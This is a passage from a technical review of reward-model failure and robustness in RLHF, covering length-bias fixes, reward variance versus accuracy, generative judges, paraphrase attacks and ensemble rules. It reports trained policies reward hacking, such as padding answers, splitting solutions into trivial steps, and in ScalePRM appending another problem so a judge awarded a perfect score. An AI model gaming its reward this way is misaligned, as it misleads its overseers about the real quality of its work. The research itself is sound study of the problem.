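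With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues then trained one DPO policy with each reward model. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 7.27 to 8.31. But DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reward model would work under PPO, where continued training can exploit its weaknesses.

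Even with the new pairs, a reward model can learn to ignore length among irrelevant responses but reward it among relevant ones, because the original comparisons still favour longer responses. Results from an earlier, simpler version of the idea are consistent with this. When Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which an on-topic response beat a random off-topic one, the correlation between reward and length fell only to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. Judges preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one 58% of the time on Stack, but 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

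Pairs of this kind also cannot reveal a feature that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with the user's stated opinion.

### Keep the language model's own features

A reward model's scalar head starts with random weights, so the first updates can damage the representations that the pretrained language model has already learned. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows this damage in models trained on 8,000 comparisons. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, ordinary training reached 65.1%, while a model whose pretrained layers stayed frozen reached 68.8%. With 400,000 comparisons, ordinary training reached 73.4% and the frozen model only 66.4%, because the frozen model could not learn enough.

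Their method, GRM, keeps the original text-generating layer next to the scalar head and trains both on the same hidden states:

loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss

The version that worked best overall uses the text loss −log σ(0.1 · log π(y|x)), where y is the preferred response and π(y|x) is the probability that the text layer gives it. For responses of ordinary length, this is almost exactly a tenth of the usual fine-tuning loss. For example, if log π(y|x) is −100, the text loss is 10. A weight of α = 0.01 on the text loss was enough. GRM reached 71.9% on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 comparisons and 79.8% with 400,000.

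GRM also improved policies, at least by the gold model's scores. Yang and colleagues trained proxies on 20,000 comparisons and ran PPO without a KL penalty. With ordinary reward models, the gold reward soon began to fall while the proxy reward climbed, whereas both rose with GRM. In best-of-n with about 400 samples, the 7-billion-parameter GRM raised the gold reward by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model.

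Yet GRM seems to do little about length. Duan and colleagues measured a correlation with length of 0.483 for a variant that uses a DPO loss as its text loss, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary model. The best-performing version ranked slightly fewer of RM-Bench's hard pairs correctly than the ordinary model. Testing against a gold model that also favors long answers would not reveal the length bias. GRM is better understood as protection against forgetting than as a correction for a particular bias.

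### Limit what the score can depend on

InfoRM, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, puts a bottleneck between the hidden state and the score. The network summarises each response as a list of features, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. It draws a random value for every feature and computes the score from those values. Besides the Bradley-Terry loss, training charges each feature

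½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

multiplied by a small coefficient. The charge is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, so that the feature is pure noise. A feature with μ = 2 and s = 0.1 carries precise information and costs 3.8 nats. It survives only if it improves the prediction of labels by enough to pay for itself.

In simulated PPO training, the gold reward kept rising with a 1.4-billion-parameter InfoRM but fell with an ordinary reward model of the same size, even when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels. GPT-4 comparisons also favored the policies trained with InfoRM on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. Its successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), found that responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay unusually far from the starting policy's responses in the bottleneck's compressed features, so the bottleneck may also help detect reward hacking.

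The bottleneck doesn't require anyone to name bad features in advance. It removes information that doesn't help to predict the labels, so it can keep a bad feature such as length, which does help. The method should therefore work better against features peculiar to individual pairs than against a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) of Duan and colleagues makes a different bet, that a sound score needs only a few features. It computes

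r(x, y) = Σ θ_k Φ_k

where θ_k measures how strongly feature k is present in the response and Φ_k is the weight of that feature for all responses. There are 1,024 features. Neither quantity can be negative, and training pulls both towards distributions in which most values are near zero. A feature that misleads the model should end up with almost no weight. The model is "Bayesian" in that it learns a distribution for each θ_k and Φ_k instead of one fixed value.

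BNRM cut the correlation between reward and length on the hard pairs from 0.488 to 0.123, although it was given no explicit information about length. Accuracy on those pairs rose by only 2.7 percentage points, to 36.3%, which is still worse than guessing. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe the learned features, and its descriptions suggest why. One of the highest-weighted features responds to numbered steps, bullet lists and clear subheadings more than to correctness. Another responds to poor replies, such as a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because no weight can be negative, both features add to the score.

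The evidence from trained policies is also weaker than it first appears. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and reported average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight benchmarks, but the benchmark results in their paper average to gains of about 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two tests, RACE and TriviaQA. For the other policy, four of the five competing methods have a higher average than BNRM.

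In a blind test on 50 prompts, two experts preferred the first policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time. This supports the training process as a whole, but it doesn't show how much BNRM contributed, because the test didn't include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model.

### Search for responses that fool the reward model

Yang and colleagues derived GRM's text loss from an adversarial problem, in which a reward model has to fit the labels while limiting the reward that the best possible policy could get from it. They replaced that policy with a formula. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues proposed adversarial training for reward models, which instead trains an actual policy to find responses that the reward model overrates and adds them to the training data as rejected examples.

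The search can find side features that nobody had thought of, including ones that depend on the prompt. But each round requires an extra policy-training run and an independent way to confirm that a high-scoring response is bad. A second reward model that also favors long answers won't catch that bias, and neither will an ensemble whose members all learned it from the same comparisons.

### Costs and combinations

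Duan and colleagues compared several of these methods on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 40,000 comparisons. The figures are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly. Only the pairs in the first column come from the same source as the training data.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
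| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| GRM and BNRM together | 74.1 | 82.4 | 75.1 | 71.8 |

BNRM trained at five times the learning rate of the baselines, so some of its lead may come from the learning rate rather than the method. Its penalty may also matter less than one would expect from its design, since BNRM still scored 72.7% on RewardBench with the penalty at a tenth of its usual strength.

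Adding GRM to BNRM brought no overall benefit here. On the newer Gemma 2 model, it slightly raised the RewardBench score but lowered scores on the other three tests. Their gains may overlap because both methods restrain the hidden features.

The changes to the reward model's architecture require little extra computation. ODIN adds one output. BNRM lengthened training by 7.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 1.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRM also computes word probabilities for the preferred responses, and its simplest version avoids keeping a second model in memory. RRM leaves the architecture unchanged and only adds training pairs.

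ODIN is the natural starting point for a team that knows its policy is getting wordier, because both people and GPT-4 preferred its policies at equal length. RRM is probably better for formatting and stock phrases that nobody has identified in advance. It changes only the data, so a team can combine it with ODIN's two heads. The team should then check accuracy separately on pairs where the better response is shorter or plainer.

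## Choose and test a reward model before using it

A team that has tried several of these corrections ends up with several candidate reward models. Training a policy against each one would show conclusively which is best, but that usually takes too much compute. Teams instead look for a measurement that takes less compute and predicts how good the policy will be, and nearly all start with accuracy.

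### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested that prediction in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same comparisons, with a different share of labels flipped for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of a proxy and a gold model. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's.

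The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could give very different ones.

Some of the slack comes from the kind of error a reward model makes. If the errors are the independent normal noise described earlier, and s is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality, then

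accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s) / π

Wen and colleagues solved this relation numerically, but the closed form follows from a standard result about correlated normal variables. An accuracy of 75% means that half the variance in the proxy reward comes from the gold reward, 67% means a quarter, and 60% means only about a tenth. If all errors were of this kind, two proxies with equal accuracy would produce the same gold reward curve under best-of-n, and that curve would never fall. In the measured curves, however, the gold reward hardly fell under any proxy with one gold model but fell under nearly all of them with another, at similar levels of accuracy.

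The best test pairs also depend on the optimization method. Reward model accuracy best predicted PPO results when the test set compared very good responses with middling ones, which is consistent with PPO optimizing aggressively and soon ceasing to produce poor responses. For best-of-n, comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

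In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models gave better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different points in their training. The evidence for a true paradox is weak, because the models that judged the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models under test, and the winning combination was the best of many noisy results. However, on relevance and completeness, the reward models that gave the best policies also gave more variable rewards, which fits later work.

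### What RewardBench 2 can and cannot predict

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder accuracy test, and checked it against both uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. A separate category covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly separating the right answers. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

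The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

With PPO, the relation between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's performance nearly disappeared. The researchers trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. PPO roughly matched the DPO result with every decent, well-matched reward model, whether its benchmark score was 49.8 or 68.5. Only the low-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a reward model whose policy peaked and then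 collapsed would look as good as one whose policy remained stable.

Two mismatches lowered the results much more than a low benchmark score did. In one, the reward model started from a different version of the language model than the policy, for example Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tulu. In the other, the reward model had trained on prompts from a different source than the PPO prompts. Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved a mismatched policy, and retuning the KL coefficient did not fix the problem. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to train a reward model from their own base model, using the data and settings of a leading reward model, instead of downloading the finished one.

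A copied recipe still leaves choices to test, including the number of training epochs. Eight of the eighteen best reward models in one collection were trained for two epochs instead of the default of one.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Policy training also depends on the distances between them, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed with a proof and an experiment. Their central quantity is the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

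Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

where the policy writes the response y and r̄(x) is the average score of its responses to that prompt. The same number is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses. It is small when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

A simple policy shows why this slows training. Give each possible response one adjustable number, a logit, and let the usual softmax function turn the logits into probabilities. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so the KL penalty has no effect on the gradient, and the gradient on a response's logit is

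π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))

A response gains probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. If all the likely responses score close to the average, these differences are close to zero, so the objective has a flat landscape and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, A to E, in order of true quality. The policy writes each of the first four a quarter of the time and almost never writes E, which is gibberish. Two reward models both use the range from 0 to 1:

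| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Second reward model | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first reward model ranks all ten pairs correctly, but almost its whole reward range lies between one response that the policy never writes and all the others, so its reward variance is 0.000125. The second ranks only four of the ten pairs correctly, but its reward variance is 0.157. The initial gradient on A, the best response, is 0.004 with the first reward model and 0.169 with the second, 45 times as large.

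Razin and colleagues proved that the problem carries over to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by any fixed amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies the minimum by ten. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins and the policy cannot soon leave the flat region.

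The result is a lower limit on time, so high variance makes fast learning possible without guaranteeing that it goes in the right direction. For the simple policy, the gold reward g initially changes at the rate

Σ π(y|x)² · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) · (g(x, y) − ḡ(x))

This sum is large only if the scores are spread out and the high scores fall on good responses. The second reward model in the example passes that test because it scores A correctly. But training with it would make a policy that almost never writes A worse, because among that policy's likely responses it would give the highest score to D, the worst of them. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train some starting policies better while another trains others better, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every starting policy.

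### The experiment with seven rewards

To test the theory, they used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. For each reward model, a different share of the prompts had response pairs generated by the policy, and the remaining pairs came from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made an artificial reward model that kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred.

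| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
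| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a policy on each reward three times, using RLOO for six epochs each time. The perfectly accurate reward with squeezed scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

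Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, as expected from the formula for the initial change in gold reward.

These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative signs mean little. Variance and on-policy accuracy also rise together among the five learned models, so those five alone can't show which of the two matters. The evidence for a separate effect of variance comes from the last two rows of the table.

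The last column shows that a team choosing among the five learned models by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the one trained with no on-policy pairs, which had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training a policy and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. Both results can be right, because flipping labels at random damages a reward model about equally on all kinds of responses, whereas changing the source of the training pairs makes it good on some kinds and bad on others.

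In a second experiment with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the gold reward. Choosing the reward model with the highest variance would therefore be a mistake.

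### When accuracy still matters

The theory covers the early part of training. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy still protects against overoptimisation later. When training against a proxy continued long enough, the gold reward levelled off sooner than with the true reward and sometimes fell. With accurate reward models, the policy also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Accuracy therefore matters more in a long training run, and a team planning a short one can give more weight to variance.

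Reward variance doesn't affect best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring response whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10. A perfectly accurate reward model therefore always picks the best of the n responses. This helps explain why accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n performance so much better than it predicted PPO performance.

The effect may also depend on the algorithm. GRPO, in its usual form, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt. This restores the size of the update when scores lie close together, but it magnifies any noise in them by the same factor. RLOO, which the main experiment used, has no such step, so a narrow spread probably slows training less under GRPO than under RLOO but harms reliability more.

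Some ranking errors do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) works out which mistakes hurt a policy during training and weights accuracy accordingly. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did. However, the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Best-of-n can miss reward model problems that appear during policy training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter reward models with different loss functions performed about equally in best-of-n, as scored by a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Under PPO, the gold reward soon fell with two of them. Best-of-n could not reveal this because it only selects among the starting policy's responses.

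### Larger reward models and longer answers

Larger proxy reward models were harder to overoptimise in the gold-model experiments. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same with far larger models in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a study of a full production recipe. They trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 comparisons, used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and compared the results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. ArenaHard scores can optionally be adjusted with style control, a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers.

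The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model got a respectable score, but the score dropped substantially when style control was on. According to the training logs, this happened because the policy had raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable under the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The largest reward model also gave the best style-controlled score and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, though coding results differed by less than 1%.

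The smallest reward model scored 92.0 on RewardBench and the largest 95.2, which gave little indication that one of them would lead the policy to pad its answers. Wang and colleagues found that a low score reliably predicted a poor policy, but the highest score did not reliably identify the best reward model.

The base model also made a large difference. A reward model based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model scored only 46.4 on RewardBench in thinking mode. With thinking switched off, it scored 91.7, still below the older Qwen2.5 model of the same size. A reward model that started from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 15 million preference pairs, did better early in training but finished slightly behind one that started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

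Wang and colleagues also found that training often became unstable or collapsed when the policy's prompts were unlike those in the reward model's data, so they took the policy's prompts from that dataset. They left out mathematics because including it lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. Training worked well even though their 72-billion-parameter reward model came from Qwen2.5 and their final policies from Qwen3. A shared starting model therefore seems less necessary than the RewardBench 2 results suggest, at least when the reward model is much larger than the policy and the prompts match.

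### Generative reward models and rubrics

When a generative reward model writes out its reasons, a tester can check those as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) compares a set of generative reward models on the share of verdicts they get right and on a stricter score that also requires the written reasons to be sound. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, all the reward models got between 73% and 76% of verdicts right, and this share correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained against them. The stricter score correlated at 0.95. A reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, will probably pick the wrong one when the policy starts to exploit that reason.

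Training a generative judge on preferences improves the policy trained against it, at least for a while. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports Elo ratings, assigned by a gold standard, for 4-billion-parameter policies trained against judges of the same size. When the judges answered directly, the policy peaked at 961 with a trained judge and 476 with an off-the-shelf one. If the ratings follow the usual chess convention, the first policy would win about 94% of comparisons with the second.

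With judges that reasoned before answering, the trained judge's policy reached 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. Reasoning therefore did not prevent overoptimisation, and a comparison at the end of the run only would have favoured the judge whose policy had the lower peak. In a separate test of checkpoints from one judge's training, the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the best policy, so higher accuracy does not guarantee a better policy with this newer method either.

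Generative judges can still be more robust than scalar ones. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a policy for empathetic conversation with each kind. Training was stable with the generative reward model, but the policy trained with the scalar model, WorldPM, severely exploited it. The generative model had an advantage in this comparison because it was specialised for empathy and WorldPM was not.

Reward models can also fail completely. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics learned to append a different problem to its answer. The generative reward model then graded the appended problem and gave a perfect score, although the policy solved almost none of the test problems. Policies also exploited rewards for correct steps. Under one scheme, they split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise the share of correct ones. Under another, they put the whole solution into a single step.

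Reward variance is worth checking because many generative judges give only whole-number scores or a pass or fail. If a judge gives 7 out of 10 to all eight responses in a group, every score equals the group average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the judge does well on a benchmark of easy pairs. Averaging several judgements of the same response, or asking for finer grades, restores some of the variance.

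General reward models have no information about what a particular user wants, and rubrics help with this weakness too. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a written rubric for each user to build pairs of responses, one that met the user's needs and one that ignored them. On the personal rubric, human raters gave the responses that met the user's needs between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5, though both scored well on general quality. The best reward model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked 75.9% of the pairs correctly in its best category.

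Those reward models were given the question without the user's history, so part of the shortfall comes from missing information. The rejected responses were also slightly less helpful in general, which may have made some pairs easier than intended. Ma and colleagues judged policies by the same kind of personal rubric and report that their benchmark predicted best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks did. This suggests that a benchmark predicts best when it measures what the policy will later have to do.

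### Rankings that flip when the wording changes

A reward model may rank two responses correctly, but its ranking may still depend on their exact wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures this by searching for rewordings that reverse a correct ranking. For each response in the pair, the method finds the five tokens that most affect the score, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at those points without changing the meaning. These steps repeat until the ranking reverses, up to 15 times.

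Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score, 84.1, among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2. It ranked 61.9% of the original harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF correctly, but the search reversed 41.0% of those correct rankings, so only about 37% of all the pairs were both correct and stable. For a 4-billion-parameter model in the same series, the search reversed 37.8% of the correct rankings. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the search reversed more than 60% of each model's correct rankings.

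Adding a sentence that called the better response possibly harmful, and another that called the worse one helpful and safe, also reversed 36.0% and 33.1% of the two models' correct rankings on the harmlessness data. This change is cruder than paraphrasing, and a person might also hesitate at such a warning, so the paraphrases are the cleaner test.

These figures describe a worst case, because the search selects the most damaging wording. An ordinary paraphrase should do less damage. But training also pushes a policy toward wording that scores well, and although the policy has no access to the reward model's gradients, it could find the same weaknesses over thousands of updates. The study did not train a policy, so it is unknown how often this happens in practice.

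It did test ways to detect and repair the problem with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the reward model's hidden state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, a classifier that used these features distinguished the successful paraphrases from the original pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one that used the raw hidden state. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's style. Neither of the two feature-based repair methods restored the correct ranking for more than 30% of the Skywork model's paraphrased harmlessness pairs.

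### Four tests before training

A team can run all of the following tests with the starting policy, the prompts it plans to train on, and a judge it trusts more than the candidate reward models. The judge should come from a different model family than the candidates, or it may share their mistakes. The sample sizes are rough guides.

1. **On-policy accuracy.** Sample two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and have people or the judge choose between them. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a difference of a point or two between candidates means little. For PPO, add pairs that set very good responses against middling ones. Break the result down by length as well.

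2. **Reward variance on the actual policy.** Score eight responses to each of several hundred prompts, compute the variance within each prompt and average the results. Then divide by the candidate's variance on a fixed, mixed collection of responses, so that a candidate gains nothing from using larger numbers. Use the result to reject candidates with very little spread, and never to pick the one with the most. If the judge gives numerical scores, the covariance between its scores and the candidate's within each prompt combines this test with the first.

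3. **Best-of-n curves.** For about 300 prompts, let each candidate choose the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 responses, and have the judge score the choices. That takes 1,500 judgements per candidate. Plot the judge's scores against the square root of the KL divergence and reject candidates whose curves peak early. At n = 256 the divergence is only about 4.5 nats, and PPO may go much further, so the last two or three candidates also need a short PPO run. Follow the judge's score and the length of the answers throughout that run, not just at the end.

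4. **Rewording.** Take several hundred pairs that the candidate ranks correctly, have a language model paraphrase both responses without seeing the scores, and count the reversals. Repeat the exercise on a smaller sample with the gradient-guided search to estimate the worst case. A reversal matters little if the original lead was 0.1, since the pair may have been close to a tie. If a paraphrase overturns a lead of two points, the wording affects the score more than the content does, and the policy can earn those points without improving its answers.

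## Combine several reward models into one score

A team that has tested several reward models can use them as an ensemble instead of keeping only the best one, scoring each response with all of them and combining the results. This approach assumes that different models will make different errors, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains. If only one of five models overrates an off-topic reply, the combined score can still be low.

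How much this helps depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose that each of k members has an error with variance σ² and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error in the average score then has variance

σ² · (1/k + ρ(k−1)/k)

Averaging five members with independent errors cuts the variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.6σ², about as much as 1.7 independent members would, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.5σ².

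*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula to show what disagreement among members can reveal. If the members share the same average error on a prompt, the expected variance of their scores for a response is σ²(1−ρ)(k−1)/k. For five members at ρ = 0.9, that is 0.08σ², so the members nearly agree, but the error in their average is still 0.92σ² and almost all the risk remains. Detecting a shared error takes an outside judge, because no calculation on the scores alone can do it. If the true quality of a response were lower and every member overrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same.

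### Five rules and what they do to one outlier

The simplest rule takes the mean of the reward models' scores, and another takes the median. Three other rules are pessimistic, meaning that disagreement between the models lowers the combined score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two of them: the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also used the mean minus the standard deviation.

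Suppose five reward models score three responses. Response A gets 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and −1.0. Response B gets 1.2 from all five. Response C gets 0.3 from four of them and 5.8 from the fifth.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Median | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.66 | 1.20 | −1.02 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.18 | 1.20 | −0.80 |

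The mean puts C first, although four of the five members give it a low score. Coste and colleagues point out that if a single member overestimates a response by enough, averaging will not stop a policy from exploiting the error. The median ignores an outlier in either direction. It scores C correctly if the fifth member is wrong, but it also discards the one low score for A. That matters only if the low score reflects a real flaw that the other members missed.

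All three pessimistic rules put B first. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune. But if one member wrongly gives a good response a low score, the combined score is low too. Under the two penalties, variance counts an unusually high score as heavily as an unusually low one, so C ends up below 0.3, the lowest score any member gave it.

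The λ in the variance penalty also needs retuning whenever the scale of the scores changes, because doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. The median, the minimum and both penalties also require the reward models to share a zero point. The penalty described earlier, on the sum of each pair's scores, gives them one.

### One formula behind the rules

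Coste and colleagues offered their rules as sensible heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) derives them from a single principle. It treats the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For the ensemble above, p gives each of the five scores a probability of one fifth.

Now imagine an adversary who can replace p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

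minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

To solve this, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define the distribution

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −β log(Q*(r)/p(r)) − β log C. Substituting this for r turns the adversary's total into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, and the effective reward is

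−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For response A at β = 1, the five values of exp(−r) are 0.135, 0.165, 0.122, 0.150 and 2.718. Their average is 0.658, and −log 0.658 is 0.42. The adversary raises the probability of the −1.0 score from 20% to 83%, which lowers the expected reward to −0.49, and the penalty for that shift adds back 0.91 to give 0.42. Response B keeps its 1.2 because all its scores are the same. Response C gets 0.52, which is between its lowest score and its mean, so the formula avoids the flaw that pushed C below every member's score.

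The mean and the minimum are the two extremes of this formula. As β grows, the penalty keeps the adversary close to p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. Response A gets 1.29 at β = 10. As β shrinks, the adversary can put nearly all the probability on the lowest score. If only one of k members gives that score, the effective reward is close to the minimum plus β log k, and the β log k term vanishes as β approaches zero. At β = 0.1, A gets −0.84. A and B get the same effective reward at a β of about 4.9.

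The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, and κ₃, the third central moment, measures how lopsided they are. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the combined score is exactly the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this formula is an approximation. At β = 1 it gives A a score of 0.66 instead of 0.42, because it ignores how lopsided A's scores are. At low β its result is too low, and below about β = 0.3 it gives A a score under −1.0.

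Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's own KL coefficient as β, so that λ needs no tuning. This looks doubtful in practice because policy training often uses coefficients far below 1. At 0.04, the value in the WebGPT length experiments, λ would be 12.5 and A would score about −16. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n with λ = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and say they equated them for simplicity. Their paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that this setting trains better policies.

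A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the relative error of the estimate with k members is √(2/(k−1)), which is about 71% for five members and 20% for 51. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the higher terms are even harder to estimate. The definition of variance also matters at this size. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squares by k, as in the table above, while Hahami and colleagues divide by k−1, which lowers A's penalised score from 0.66 to 0.48.

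Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with no adversary, β log E[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. At β = 1, A gets 1.75, well above its mean. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimisation tends to select overrated responses, so a high score is more likely to be an error when the members disagree on it than an ordinary average would suggest.

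### What separate members cost

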